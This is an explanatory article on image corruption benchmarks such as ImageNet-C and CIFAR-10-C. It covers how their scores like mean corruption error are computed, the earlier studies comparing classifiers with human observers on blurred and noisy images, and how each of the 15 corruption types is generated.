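# Image corruption benchmarks and how they are scored

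## What a corruption benchmark is and what it measures

An image corruption benchmark is a set of deliberately degraded photographs for testing image classifiers. Its makers use software to add noise, blur, fog, compression or other faults to labeled photographs, then count how often a classifier still names the object correctly. A corruption lowers the quality of an image without changing the object's class, as when snow is added to a photograph of a bus. The best-known suite is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Researchers still test on it, for example in *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on training more robust networks.

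### Classifiers, test images and reference networks

An image classifier assigns an image a label from a fixed list, usually by scoring every label and picking the highest. Top-1 error is the share of test images for which that first guess is wrong, and accuracy is the share for which it is right. Clean error is the top-1 error on uncorrupted test images. Results for ImageNet often also include the more lenient top-5 error, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the classifier's top five guesses. For example, if a photograph of a dog on a sofa has the official label "dog", a classifier that guesses "sofa" first is still counted as right if "dog" is among its other four guesses.

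Most of the suites use photographs from ImageNet. Its competition version has 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Paid online workers voted on whether each candidate picture showed the object, and when the organizers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. According to ImageNet (2012), the official page for that year's competition, the organizers released the validation labels but not the test labels. Researchers outside the competition therefore test on the 50,000 validation images, and ImageNet-C consists of degraded copies of them.

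CIFAR-10 is a small alternative that takes little compute. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 color images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, including frog, ship and truck, with 10,000 reserved for testing.

Two networks often serve as points of reference. AlexNet, from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), has 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. ResNet-50, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), has 50 layers. Its shortcut connections carry a signal past a few layers and add it to their output, so those layers only have to learn a correction to their input. He, Zhang and colleagues found that this made very deep networks much easier to train. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured a clean error of 43.5%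 for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50. They used AlexNet as their baseline model, comparing other networks' errors with its errors, and tried most of their robustness methods on ResNet-50.

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images. Kaiming He and colleagues took a random crop of each picture or of its mirror image, which is still standard practice. Krizhevsky reports that one network's test error on CIFAR-10 was 18% without augmentation and 11% with it. Augmentation also complicates corruption testing, because an alteration used in training may closely resemble one in the test.

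### Three kinds of robustness

"Robust" can mean several things, and Hendrycks and Dietterich separate three of them. Write *f* for the classifier and (*x*, *y*) for an image and its correct label, drawn from the ordinary distribution of images *D*. Let *C* be a set of corruptions. Corruption robustness is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

A corruption benchmark applies each corruption to the test images, measures a model's accuracy, and averages the results over the corruptions. The definition weights each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the real world, but nobody has good figures for that. In practice, ImageNet-C gives its 15 corruption types equal weight, so frosted glass counts as much as JPEG compression.

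Perturbation robustness concerns changes so small that a person would barely notice them. With a set of perturbations $\mathcal{E}$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim \mathcal{E}}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x))\big]$$

or the average chance that the prediction stays the same. The correct label *y* plays no part in the comparison. A useless program that answers "frog" to every picture would get a perfect score.

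Adversarial robustness replaces the average with the worst case:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

Here δ is a change to the pixel values whose size, by some chosen measure, must stay under a small budget *b*. An attacker looks for the δ that does the most damage to this particular classifier. Read literally, the formula uses one δ for all images, but the usual measure is stricter and lets the attacker choose a different δ for each. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every allowed change. A common budget on CIFAR-10 lets every color value change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Computing the worst case exactly is generally infeasible, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have, and the accuracy they measure is only an upper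 bound on the true figure. Corruption robustness can be measured directly by running the classifier on the corrupted images once they exist.

A single photograph can show how corruption, perturbation and adversarial robustness differ. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a picture of a tree frog, both in its original form and under moderate impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels to extreme values. It passes the corruption test on this picture. If shifting the frame one pixel to the left changes its answer to "bullfrog", it fails the perturbation test. A second classifier answers "bullfrog" for the original, the shifted copy and the noisy copy. It passes the perturbation test because its answer never changed, but fails the corruption test because the answer was wrong. An attacker who knows the first classifier's weights might also find a way to make it answer "bus" with a change far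 fainter than the impulse noise. Random noise is very unlikely to produce that particular change, so a classifier that withstands a lot of noise may still be vulnerable to an attack.

The ranking of real networks also depends on what is measured. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested VGG-19, an older 19-layer design, and ResNet-18, a small relative of ResNet-50. VGG-19 has the lower error on clean images (27.6% against 30.2%) but the higher error score on corrupted ones (88.9 against 84.7, where AlexNet is 100). On sequences of nearly identical frames, VGG-19's prediction changes less often, at 66.9% of AlexNet's rate compared with 72.8% for ResNet-18.

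The relationship between adversarial robustness and the other two is less settled. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two attributes are independent. However, Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks also tended to be clearly more accurate on corrupted images, particularly when they were trained against changes measured by Euclidean distance. Hendrycks and Dietterich also report that an adversarial defense that other researchers had already broken still reduced prediction flips on small images by 41%. Independence therefore seems too strong as a general claim about trained networks. But the definitions don't link these quantities, and a result for one can't replace a measurement of another.

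### Five choices behind every score

Building a corruption suite requires choosing the source images, the transformations, the severity schedule (how strong each transformation is at each level), the rule for combining the results, and what models may train on. Each choice changes what the final score means.

The source images determine the classes, the resolution and a model's baseline error on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in an earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), that results on corrupted 32×32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones. This is a good reason not to treat a CIFAR-10 result as a forecast for ImageNet. The same corruptions can also be applied to different photographs, as *Suppress and Diversify* does with ImageNetV2, a newer collection of test photographs for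 the ImageNet classes. A model's errors there come partly from the corruption and partly from a natural distribution shift, the difference between one set of real photographs and another.

A benchmark with too narrow a range of corruptions can make a harmful change look like an improvement. Hendrycks and Dietterich added a denoising step before a ResNet-50, and its corruption score worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the likely cause is that the denoiser smoothed away fine detail even in images without noise, so the losses on other corruptions outweighed the gain on noise. On a suite containing only noise, the same step would probably have improved the score. Corruptions with the same name can also differ between suites. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs' versions of "Gaussian blur" and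 found that they used different models of blur, with different strengths at the same numbered level. Even a broad suite covers only the corruptions its designers thought of, and Croce and colleagues warn that a good result on their leaderboard does not guarantee safety in real use.

ImageNet-C has five severity levels, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). Becker and colleagues measured how far the corrupted images departed from the originals and found that the steps between levels were uneven, and that level 3 of one corruption could distort an image much more than level 3 of another. Difficulty also varies widely between corruptions. Averaged over the five levels, AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of images under changed brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise.

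Researchers use different parts of the severity scale. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports results only at level 5, following earlier work on models that adjust during testing. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 on the grounds that the object is often no longer visible. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting accuracies are not comparable, even when both are reported as ImageNet-C.

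Croce and colleagues combine results in the simplest way, by averaging accuracy over all corruption types and severity levels. ImageNet-C's mean corruption error (mCE) divides a model's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's before averaging, and a lower score is better. *LCA* (2026), a paper on models that learn new classes over time, averages accuracy on corrupted images with accuracy on perturbed ones, so a gain on one can hide an equal loss on the other. Any average has this weakness to some degree. For example, a model with 80% accuracy on both blur and noise has the same average accuracy as one with 95% on blur and 65% on noise, but someone choosing a camera system for night use would want to know which model they had.

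The number of corruption types in the average also varies. *LCA* averages over 19 types, the standard 15 plus four that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning models before the test. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports results on all 19 but uses the original 15 for comparisons with published results.

A corruption benchmark measures how networks handle unfamiliar distortions only if its rules bar training on those distortions. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted pictures sorted into 16 classes. The networks consistently beat human observers on the exact distortion they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) fell to chance level on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount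 and looks much the same to a person. High accuracy on a corruption used in training is therefore very weak evidence of accuracy on a new one.

In 2018 Hendrycks and Dietterich ruled out training on any of the 75 combinations of corruption type and level in ImageNet-C. In their 2019 paper, they only discouraged such training and asked researchers to disclose it. They allowed training with other distortions, ordinary cropping and mirroring, and any additional images.

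That last permission has since become a problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that many current models learn from huge collections of web images, which already contain plenty of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's in one such collection, LAION. They also compared image statistics using a standard distance between sets of pictures. ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, while their own suite of deliberately bizarre distortions was about 70. This is decent evidence that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer new to such models. But neither this evidence nor the ImageNet-C score alone establishes how much of the models' higher accuracy comes from having seen similar pictures and how much from better generalization.

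### Accuracy under corruption and loss of accuracy

Even with all five choices fixed, a model's robustness can be reported as its accuracy on corrupted images or as the drop from its accuracy on clean ones. Suppose model A has 90% accuracy on clean images and 70% on corrupted ones, while model B goes from 75% to 68%. Model A is more accurate on corrupted images, but model B loses only 7 percentage points, compared with 20 for model A. Calling either model "more robust" is therefore ambiguous without saying which measure is meant.

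The same thing happens with real networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich publish AlexNet's average error on each corruption. Multiplying ResNet-50's normalized scores by those errors gives its approximate error rates, and subtracting these from 100% gives its accuracies.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under corruption | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 90% | 70% | 20 |
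| Model B (invented) | 75% | 68% | 7 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | about 39% | about 37 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | about 21% | about 35 |

ResNet-50 is nearly twice as accurate as AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops slightly more from clean images to corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure this drop separately with a score called relative mCE, on which ResNet-50 gets 105.0 and AlexNet gets 100. They conclude that ResNet-50 does better on corrupted images mostly because it is better at recognition in general, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

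Which figure to use depends on the question. Someone choosing a classifier for foggy roads should take model A, because accuracy in fog is what matters there. Someone who wants to know whether a new training method makes a network less sensitive to fog also needs the loss, because a method that raises clean and foggy accuracy by the same amount has not reduced the sensitivity. But the loss alone is misleading. A classifier that guesses at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a loss of zero, because it is right 0.1% of the time both on clean images and in fog.

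## Studies of image quality and network accuracy before ImageNet-C

Before ImageNet-C, researchers studying how image quality affects classifiers chose their own types and strengths of degradation. An early example is n-MNIST, which Basu, Karki and colleagues introduced in *Learning Sparse Feature Representations using Probabilistic Quadtrees and Deep Belief Nets* (2015). It contains three altered versions of MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale handwritten digits: one with Gaussian noise, one with motion blur, and one with both noise and reduced contrast. The largest conventional network they tried misread 1.9% of the original digits, 3.7% of the blurred ones and 69.7% of the noisy ones. Because n-MNIST has no severity levels, these figures don't show how much noise a network can tolerate. It also has no version with reduced contrast alone, so the effect of contrast can't be separated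 from that of noise.

### Dodge and Karam's tests on ImageNet

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, turned to ordinary photographs and varied the strength of the degradation. They took ten pictures from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, or 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images, and made about 50 degraded copies of each image.

| Corruption | What sets the strength | Range | Effect on accuracy |
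|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation of the blur, in pixels | 1 to 9, in steps of 1 | Large losses even at moderate strengths |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of the random values added to each color component | 10 to 100, in steps of 10 | Large losses; below 20% on average at 90 |
| JPEG compression | Quality setting (100 is best) | 2 to 20, in steps of 2 | Little loss until quality falls below 10 |
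| JPEG2000 compression | Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of closeness to the original | 20 to 40, in steps of 2 | Little loss until PSNR falls below 30 |
| Reduced contrast | Blending factor between the photograph and plain gray | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 | Much smaller losses than for blur or noise |

They left out JPEG settings above 20 because a trial run had shown almost no loss there.

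The four networks were a copy of AlexNet, a modified relative of it called VGG-CNN-S, the deeper VGG-16, and GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet runs filters of several sizes side by side and has 7 million parameters, compared with VGG-16's 138 million. All four were trained on ImageNet photographs. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet lost accuracy more slowly than the other two as noise increased, and VGG-16 did best overall. But all four were sensitive to blur and noise, so the weakness was not limited to one design.

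To find out why, Dodge and Karam examined VGG-16's responses to a photograph of a Persian cat. The first layer of such a network has small filters that respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these responses into more complex patterns. Blur changed the first layer's responses only slightly but changed the last convolutional layer's responses greatly. Noise activated many of the first layer's filters because they respond to fine detail, which noise adds throughout the image. By the last convolutional layer, the responses no longer looked noisy, but they were very different from those for the clean picture. Dodge and Karam suggest that the networks may depend on texture, which blur removes.

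A single cat image is weak evidence that distortions cause problems in a network's early layers, but a later result fits that idea. In *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017) retrained a small CIFAR-10 network on blurred and noisy images. Adjusting only the first three of its five trainable layers worked about as well as adjusting all of them.

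### Accuracy curves and averages

Dodge and Karam plotted each network's accuracy against the strength of each corruption and gave no overall score. A curve shows where accuracy starts to fall and how steeply, and an average can hide both. Suppose one network's accuracy falls steadily over five strengths of blur, from 70% to 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%. Another stays at 70% for three strengths and then drops to 30% and 10%. Both average 50%, but the network with the sudden drop is the better choice for a camera that produces only mild blur, and the worse one if the blur is often severe.

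An average also depends on which corruption strengths it includes. Four of Dodge and Karam's ten JPEG quality settings are below 10, the range in which accuracy starts to fall. If they had used 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 instead, the same networks would have looked almost unaffected by compression.

Curves alone don't rank the networks. Four networks and five corruptions make 20 curves, and one network can be ahead at mild strengths and behind at severe ones. Deciding which network is more robust requires a rule for combining the curves.

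### Comparisons with human observers

Dodge and Karam noted in 2016 that people could still easily recognize the pictures at a noise level of 90, but they hadn't measured this. For *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), they recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. Participants studied 25 clean examples of each breed beforehand and could look at them again during the test. The blur ranged from 2 to 10 and the noise from 40 to 200. The noise went that high because people in a trial run still did well at 100.

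After the researchers dropped one participant who had scored 8%, people identified 92.9% of the clean pictures correctly, about the same as the networks. On corrupted pictures, people were much more accurate than the networks, even those trained on the same corruption. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while networks lost it faster under noise. Severity levels that make blur and noise equally hard for people would therefore leave noise harder for networks.

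The procedure may have raised the human participants' scores somewhat. Each picture appeared first at its strongest corruption. A correct answer also counted for every milder level, and after a wrong answer the picture came back later in a milder form. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would therefore get up to five tries per picture and score about 41% at the mildest level. A network that gives every picture the same label would score only 10%, and at high strengths the networks without special training labeled most pictures as one or two breeds. This difference remains even though Dodge and Karam tested people and networks in the same way.

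Lucky guesses can't explain the whole gap between human and network accuracy. In a laboratory follow-up, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) showed eight people pictures from eight easily distinguished classes for a tenth of a second, too briefly for any eye movement. Networks trained on the corruption came close to human accuracy at most levels but fell behind at the strongest ones, where everyone had only one try per picture.

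Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, avoided the problem by never showing a participant the same picture twice. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a patch of noise to interrupt visual processing. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories. Five people took part in the noise experiment. In the table, a noise width of 0.1 means each pixel's brightness shifts at random by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

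| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at noise width 0.1 | Noise width at which accuracy is about 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 |

VGG-16 was more accurate than people on pictures without noise, but much less accurate with a little noise. The last column uses the same curves to give the amount of noise that lowers accuracy to a fixed target. People tolerated 3.5 times as much noise as VGG-16 before reaching it. This threshold depends less on the range of noise strengths tested than an average does, but researchers still have to choose the target accuracy.

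The networks' errors were also concentrated in particular categories, which an accuracy figure alone would not show. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet labeled 92% of all pictures "bottle" and VGG-16 labeled 62.5% of them "dog", while people still spread their answers over the 16 categories.

People have seen fog, snow and dim light all their lives, while these networks had trained mostly on good photographs, so the comparison could be unfair. Geirhos and colleagues address this objection with a computer-generated distortion called an eidolon, which scrambles a picture's local structure in a way that hardly anyone meets in daily life. At a medium setting, people were right 75.3% of the time and the networks 38.3%. Familiarity with the particular distortion therefore can't fully explain the gap, although a lifetime of varied seeing may still help people more generally.

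In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve kinds of image change and 82,880 human trials, and replaced AlexNet and VGG-16 with ResNet-152 and VGG-19. The networks matched people on minor color changes, such as conversion to grayscale. People did slightly better on low contrast and much better on noise, blur and rotation.

### Training on corrupted images

If networks do badly on blurred images because they have rarely seen any, training them on such images should help. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, tried this by fine-tuning VGG-16, which means briefly training the finished network on new images. They simulated defocus by spreading each pixel over a disk, subject motion by spreading it along a straight line, and camera shake by spreading it along a random path. The table gives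 top-5 accuracy on the ImageNet validation images.

| Test images | No fine-tuning | Sharp images and four strengths of defocus | Sharp images and camera shake | Strong defocus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 16.1% |
| Strong defocus (radius 8) | 61.0% | 87.0% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Horizontal motion (8 pixels) | 83.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 28.0% |

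This study found mixed results on whether training on one type of blur helps with others, though Hendrycks and Dietterich cite it as showing that such training is not enough to generalize. Training on camera shake helped with every blur in the table, while training on defocus helped with camera shake but slightly hurt accuracy on horizontal motion. Vasiljevic and colleagues point out that defocus removes fine detail in all directions, while straight-line motion removes it in only one. A network trained on strong defocus alone did best on that blur and was nearly useless on sharp pictures.

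The same experiments showed that a shared benchmark that sets blur radius in pixels must also fix the image size. Without fine-tuning, VGG-16 scored 61.0% on strong defocus when the shorter side of the picture was 256 pixels, but 22.5% when it was 512, because enlarging a picture also enlarges its blur. Vasiljevic and colleagues therefore resized all the pictures to one scale before blurring them.

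Blur and noise are less alike than two kinds of blur, and fine-tuning on one transferred much worse to the other. In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) plotted accuracy against distortion strength and scored each network by the area under the curve, scaled so that 1 means perfect accuracy at every strength. On 50 ImageNet classes, fine-tuning VGG-16 on noise raised its noise score from 0.52 to 0.77 but its blur score only from 0.28 to 0.30. Fine-tuning on blur raised the blur score to 0.67 and lowered the noise score to 0.49. Averaging the two scores gives 0.54 for the network tuned on noise and 0.58 for the one tuned on blur, which obscures how unevenly each handles the two distortions.

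Their solution was a "mixture of experts". Three networks, one each for clean, noisy and blurred images, process the picture, and a small fourth network sets the weight of each answer. The mixture scored 0.78 on noise and 0.68 on blur, against 0.77 and 0.63 for a single network trained on both. This method works only for corruptions that the designer expects. Yim and Sohn (2017), in *Enhancing the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks on Quality Degraded Datasets*, object that the mixture needs examples of each corruption at training time. They trained without corrupted images and tested on three kinds of noise and on JPEG compression, at four levels that they picked by hand.

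In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues tested whether training on a wider range of corruptions would help networks handle new ones. They trained each network on eight types of images at once, leaving out either uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise. The networks reached high accuracy on all eight types but only 11 to 14% on the noise left out. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise gets over 70%. They trained these networks from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet, so the result doesn't rule out better transfer with far more data.

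### CURE-OR and severity levels set by eye

Hendrycks and Dietterich posted the first version of their ImageNet-C paper in July 2018, before both the larger Geirhos study, from August, and *CURE-OR*. For *CURE-OR*, Temel, Lee and AlRegib (2018) took their own photographs of 100 everyday objects, with five cameras, from five sides and against five backgrounds. They then used software to change the exposure, contrast, sharpness and size, and to add salt-and-pepper noise or the marks of a dirty lens. Each object appears under every condition in the resulting million images, so a researcher can trace a loss of accuracy to one cause.

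Three people set the severity levels by looking at the pictures on a large screen. At level 1 the change had to be visible without hindering recognition. At level 5 the object had to be hardly recognizable, or any further change had to make little visible difference. The levels in between were evenly spaced.

Distortion levels that look even to people may not be even for a classifier. Temel and colleagues compared the accuracy of two commercial recognition services with three automatic measures of image quality. PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel, tracked accuracy best for six of the eight types of change. Yet for every type of distortion, at least one of the other two measures better predicted how people rate image quality.

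The services were hard to score because neither has a complete public list of possible labels. The researchers had to decide which labels to accept as correct, and for a Coca-Cola bottle they accepted "beverage", "soda" and even "glass". ImageNet's fixed list of classes avoids this problem. On ten objects that both services could recognize, Amazon Rekognition had a correct label among its top five for 26.0% of the color images, and Microsoft's service did for 7.6%.

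### Why the results are hard to compare

"Robust to Gaussian noise" meant something different in each study because the noise levels differed. The strongest noise that Zhou and colleagues used had a standard deviation of 4. The mildest in Dodge and Karam's 2016 study was 10, and their dog-breed test started at 40. The dog-breed test used 200 pictures, while Zhou and colleagues used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The studies also reported different measures, which were top-1 errors, top-5 accuracies, thresholds or areas under curves.

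The networks were also trained differently. Zhou and colleagues cut AlexNet's top-1 error on corrupted ImageNet pictures from 53.1% to 47.7% by fine-tuning it on the same mixture of blur and noise that they used in the test. Dodge and Karam's 2016 networks were not fine-tuned on the distortions used to test them, so the results are not comparable.

Before ImageNet-C, no study had supplied a common set of corrupted ImageNet images with fixed severity levels, a single overall score and a rule against training on the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to provide all of these, partly to stop researchers from choosing the corruptions and severity levels that suited their own methods.

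## ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C: how the corrupted images are made

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five severity levels, to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This produced 75 corrupted copies of each image, or 3.75 million images in total. They sorted the types into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital. The table shows what each type represents and AlexNet's top-1 error on it, averaged over the five levels. AlexNet's error on the clean images is 43.5%.

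| Family | Type | What it stands for | AlexNet's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | 88.6% |
| | Shot noise | Chance variation in the light reaching a camera | 89.4% |
| | Impulse noise | Bit errors in the image data | 92.3% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A lens out of focus | 82.0% |
| | Glass blur | A frosted window | 82.6% |
| | Motion blur | A fast-moving camera | 78.6% |
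| | Zoom blur | A camera moving quickly toward the object | 79.8% |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 86.7% |
| | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7% |
| | Fog | Fog | 81.9% |
| | Brightness | Changes in daylight | 56.5% |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting and the object's color | 85.3% |
| | Elastic transformation | Stretching and squeezing of small regions | 64.6% |
| | Pixelation | Enlargement of a low-resolution image | 71.8% |
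| | JPEG compression | Lossy file compression | 60.7% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich also released the code that makes the corrupted images. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, contains an adapted copy with the settings for every corruption type and severity level. Most of the functions in this copy work on the red, green and blue values of each pixel, rescaled to run from 0 (none of that color) to 1 (full strength).

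### Noise

Gaussian noise imitates the grain of photographs taken in low light. The program adds a separate random number to each of a pixel's three color values, then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The random numbers come from a normal distribution centered on zero, so small changes are common and large ones rare. The standard deviation rises from 0.08 at severity level 1 to 0.38 at level 5. On the 0-to-255 scale that Dodge and Karam used in 2016, this is about 20 to 97, which covers most of the range they tested.

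Shot noise has a physical cause. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reaches one spot on a camera sensor varies by chance. For a color value *x*, the program draws a random count from a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events happen in a fixed time. It then converts the count back into a color value:

$$x' = \frac{\text{Poisson}(c\,x)}{c}$$

Here *c* is the average photon count for a color value of 1. It falls from 60 at level 1 to 3 at level 5, and fewer photons mean more noise. The standard deviation of the result is $\sqrt{x/c}$, so bright areas change most and pure black doesn't change at all. At level 5 the only possible results are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the program sets anything higher to 1. Each pixel has three color values, so the picture can have at most 64 colors.

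Impulse noise, a color version of salt-and-pepper noise, replaces some color values with 0 or 1. The program picks the red, green and blue values independently, so most of the specks are colored rather than black or white. The share of replaced values rises from 3% at level 1 to 27% at level 5. Because each pixel has three values, about 61% of pixels have at least one replaced value at level 5.

### Blur

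Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average of a disk of pixels around it, much as Vasiljevic and colleagues did in 2016. The radius of the disk grows from 3 pixels to 10, where it covers more than 300 pixels.

Glass blur first smooths the picture slightly with a Gaussian blur, a weighted average in which nearby pixels count most. It then goes through the pixels, swapping each one with a randomly chosen neighbor, and smooths the picture again. The swaps break up outlines but keep the overall layout, much as textured glass does. Each level sets the width of the smoothing, the maximum swap distance and the number of swapping passes. Level 3 makes three passes with swaps of up to 2 pixels, while level 5 makes two passes with swaps of up to 4.

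Motion blur averages pixels along a short line at a random angle, with the most weight on the middle of the line. In YAMLE's version, the line is 21 pixels long at level 1, 31 at levels 2, 3 and 4, and 41 at level 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ only in how much weight the ends of the line get. Zoom blur averages the image with a series of enlarged copies of itself. The largest copy is about 10% bigger than the original at level 1 and 30% bigger at level 5. The center of the image stays fairly sharp and the edges smear outward.

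### Weather

To make fog, the program first creates a random map of thick and thin patches with the diamond-square algorithm, a method that game and film makers use for artificial landscapes. It works from coarse to fine:

1. Start with values at the corners of a large square.
2. Set the center of the square to the average of its four corners plus a random number.
3. Set the middle of each side to the average of the four nearest known points plus another random number.
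4. Repeat both steps on the smaller squares that result, with smaller random numbers each time, until every pixel has a value.

The large random numbers at the start produce broad banks of fog, and the small ones at the end produce wisps. The program rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and mixes it into the photograph. For a photograph whose brightest value is 1, the result is

$$x' = \frac{x + c\,m}{1 + c}$$

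where *m* is the map's value at that pixel and *c* is the strength of the fog. At level 1, *c* is 1.5 and the original photograph keeps 40% of its weight. At level 5, *c* is 3 and it keeps 25%. The random numbers also shrink more slowly at the higher levels, which makes the fog patchier. Every image gets its own fog, because Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted some variation within each level wherever possible. The distance to the objects in the scene plays no part, so a nearby dog and a distant hill get equally thick fog on average.

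To add frost, the program picks a photograph of frost at random, cuts out a random piece and adds it to the test image. At level 1, the test image keeps 100% of its brightness and the frost keeps 40%. At level 5, the test image keeps 60% and the frost 75%. The two percentages add up to more than 100% at every level, so frost also brightens the picture, and light areas can turn plain white. YAMLE's copy includes six frost photographs, but the program chooses only from the first five.

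Snow starts as a layer of random gray dots. The program enlarges the dots, deletes those darker than a threshold and smears the rest into streaks. It then whitens the photograph a little and adds the streaks twice, the second time upside down. Seven numbers control this process at each severity level.

To apply the brightness corruption, the program converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value (roughly its brightness) and adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to the value. It never darkens pictures, so a network's brightness score doesn't measure how well it handles dim light, such as at dusk.

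### Digital corruptions

The contrast program, too, can only lower contrast. It moves every color value toward that color's average over the whole picture. At level 1 a value keeps 40% of its distance from the average, and at level 5 it keeps 5%, which leaves a nearly uniform picture.

Pixelation shrinks the image and then enlarges it to its original size. At level 5, the program reduces the width and height to a quarter, so a 224×224 image shrinks to 56×56 pixels and shows visible squares when enlarged.

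Elastic transformation is the only type for which Hendrycks and Dietterich name no everyday cause. The program picks three points near the middle of the picture, moves each one at random and skews the whole picture to match. It then shifts each pixel by a random amount, smoothed so that neighboring pixels move together. On a 224-pixel image, the three points move by up to 22 pixels in each direction at level 1, up to 45 at level 2 and less than 5 at levels 3 to 5. The smoothing is also much narrower from level 3 on. Levels 1 and 2 therefore mostly skew or bend the whole picture, while levels 3 to 5 cover it in fine ripples.

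JPEG compression splits an image into 8×8-pixel blocks, represents each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. Lower quality settings round more coarsely, which removes fine detail and leaves visible edges between the blocks. ImageNet-C uses quality settings from 25 down to 7. Dodge and Karam had found little loss of accuracy until quality fell below 10, and only level 5 uses a setting that low. AlexNet, however, appears to lose accuracy before level 5. Its average error is 60.7%, but the average would have been only 54.8% if it had kept its clean error at levels 1 to 4 and missed every image at level 5.

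### Hand-set severity levels

The severity settings are fixed lists of numbers that Hendrycks and Dietterich chose by hand.

| Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Contrast: share of the difference from the average that remains | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| JPEG: quality setting | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

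The noise grows by roughly half at each step. Contrast falls by 10 percentage points at a time until the last step, which halves it. The settings for different corruption types aren't matched on any common measure, so level 3 only means "stronger than level 2 of the same type", and even that is doubtful for elastic transformation. There is no reason to expect a network to lose as much accuracy on level 3 of contrast as on level 3 of JPEG compression. The unevenness that Becker and colleagues measured between types is what one would expect from settings chosen this way.

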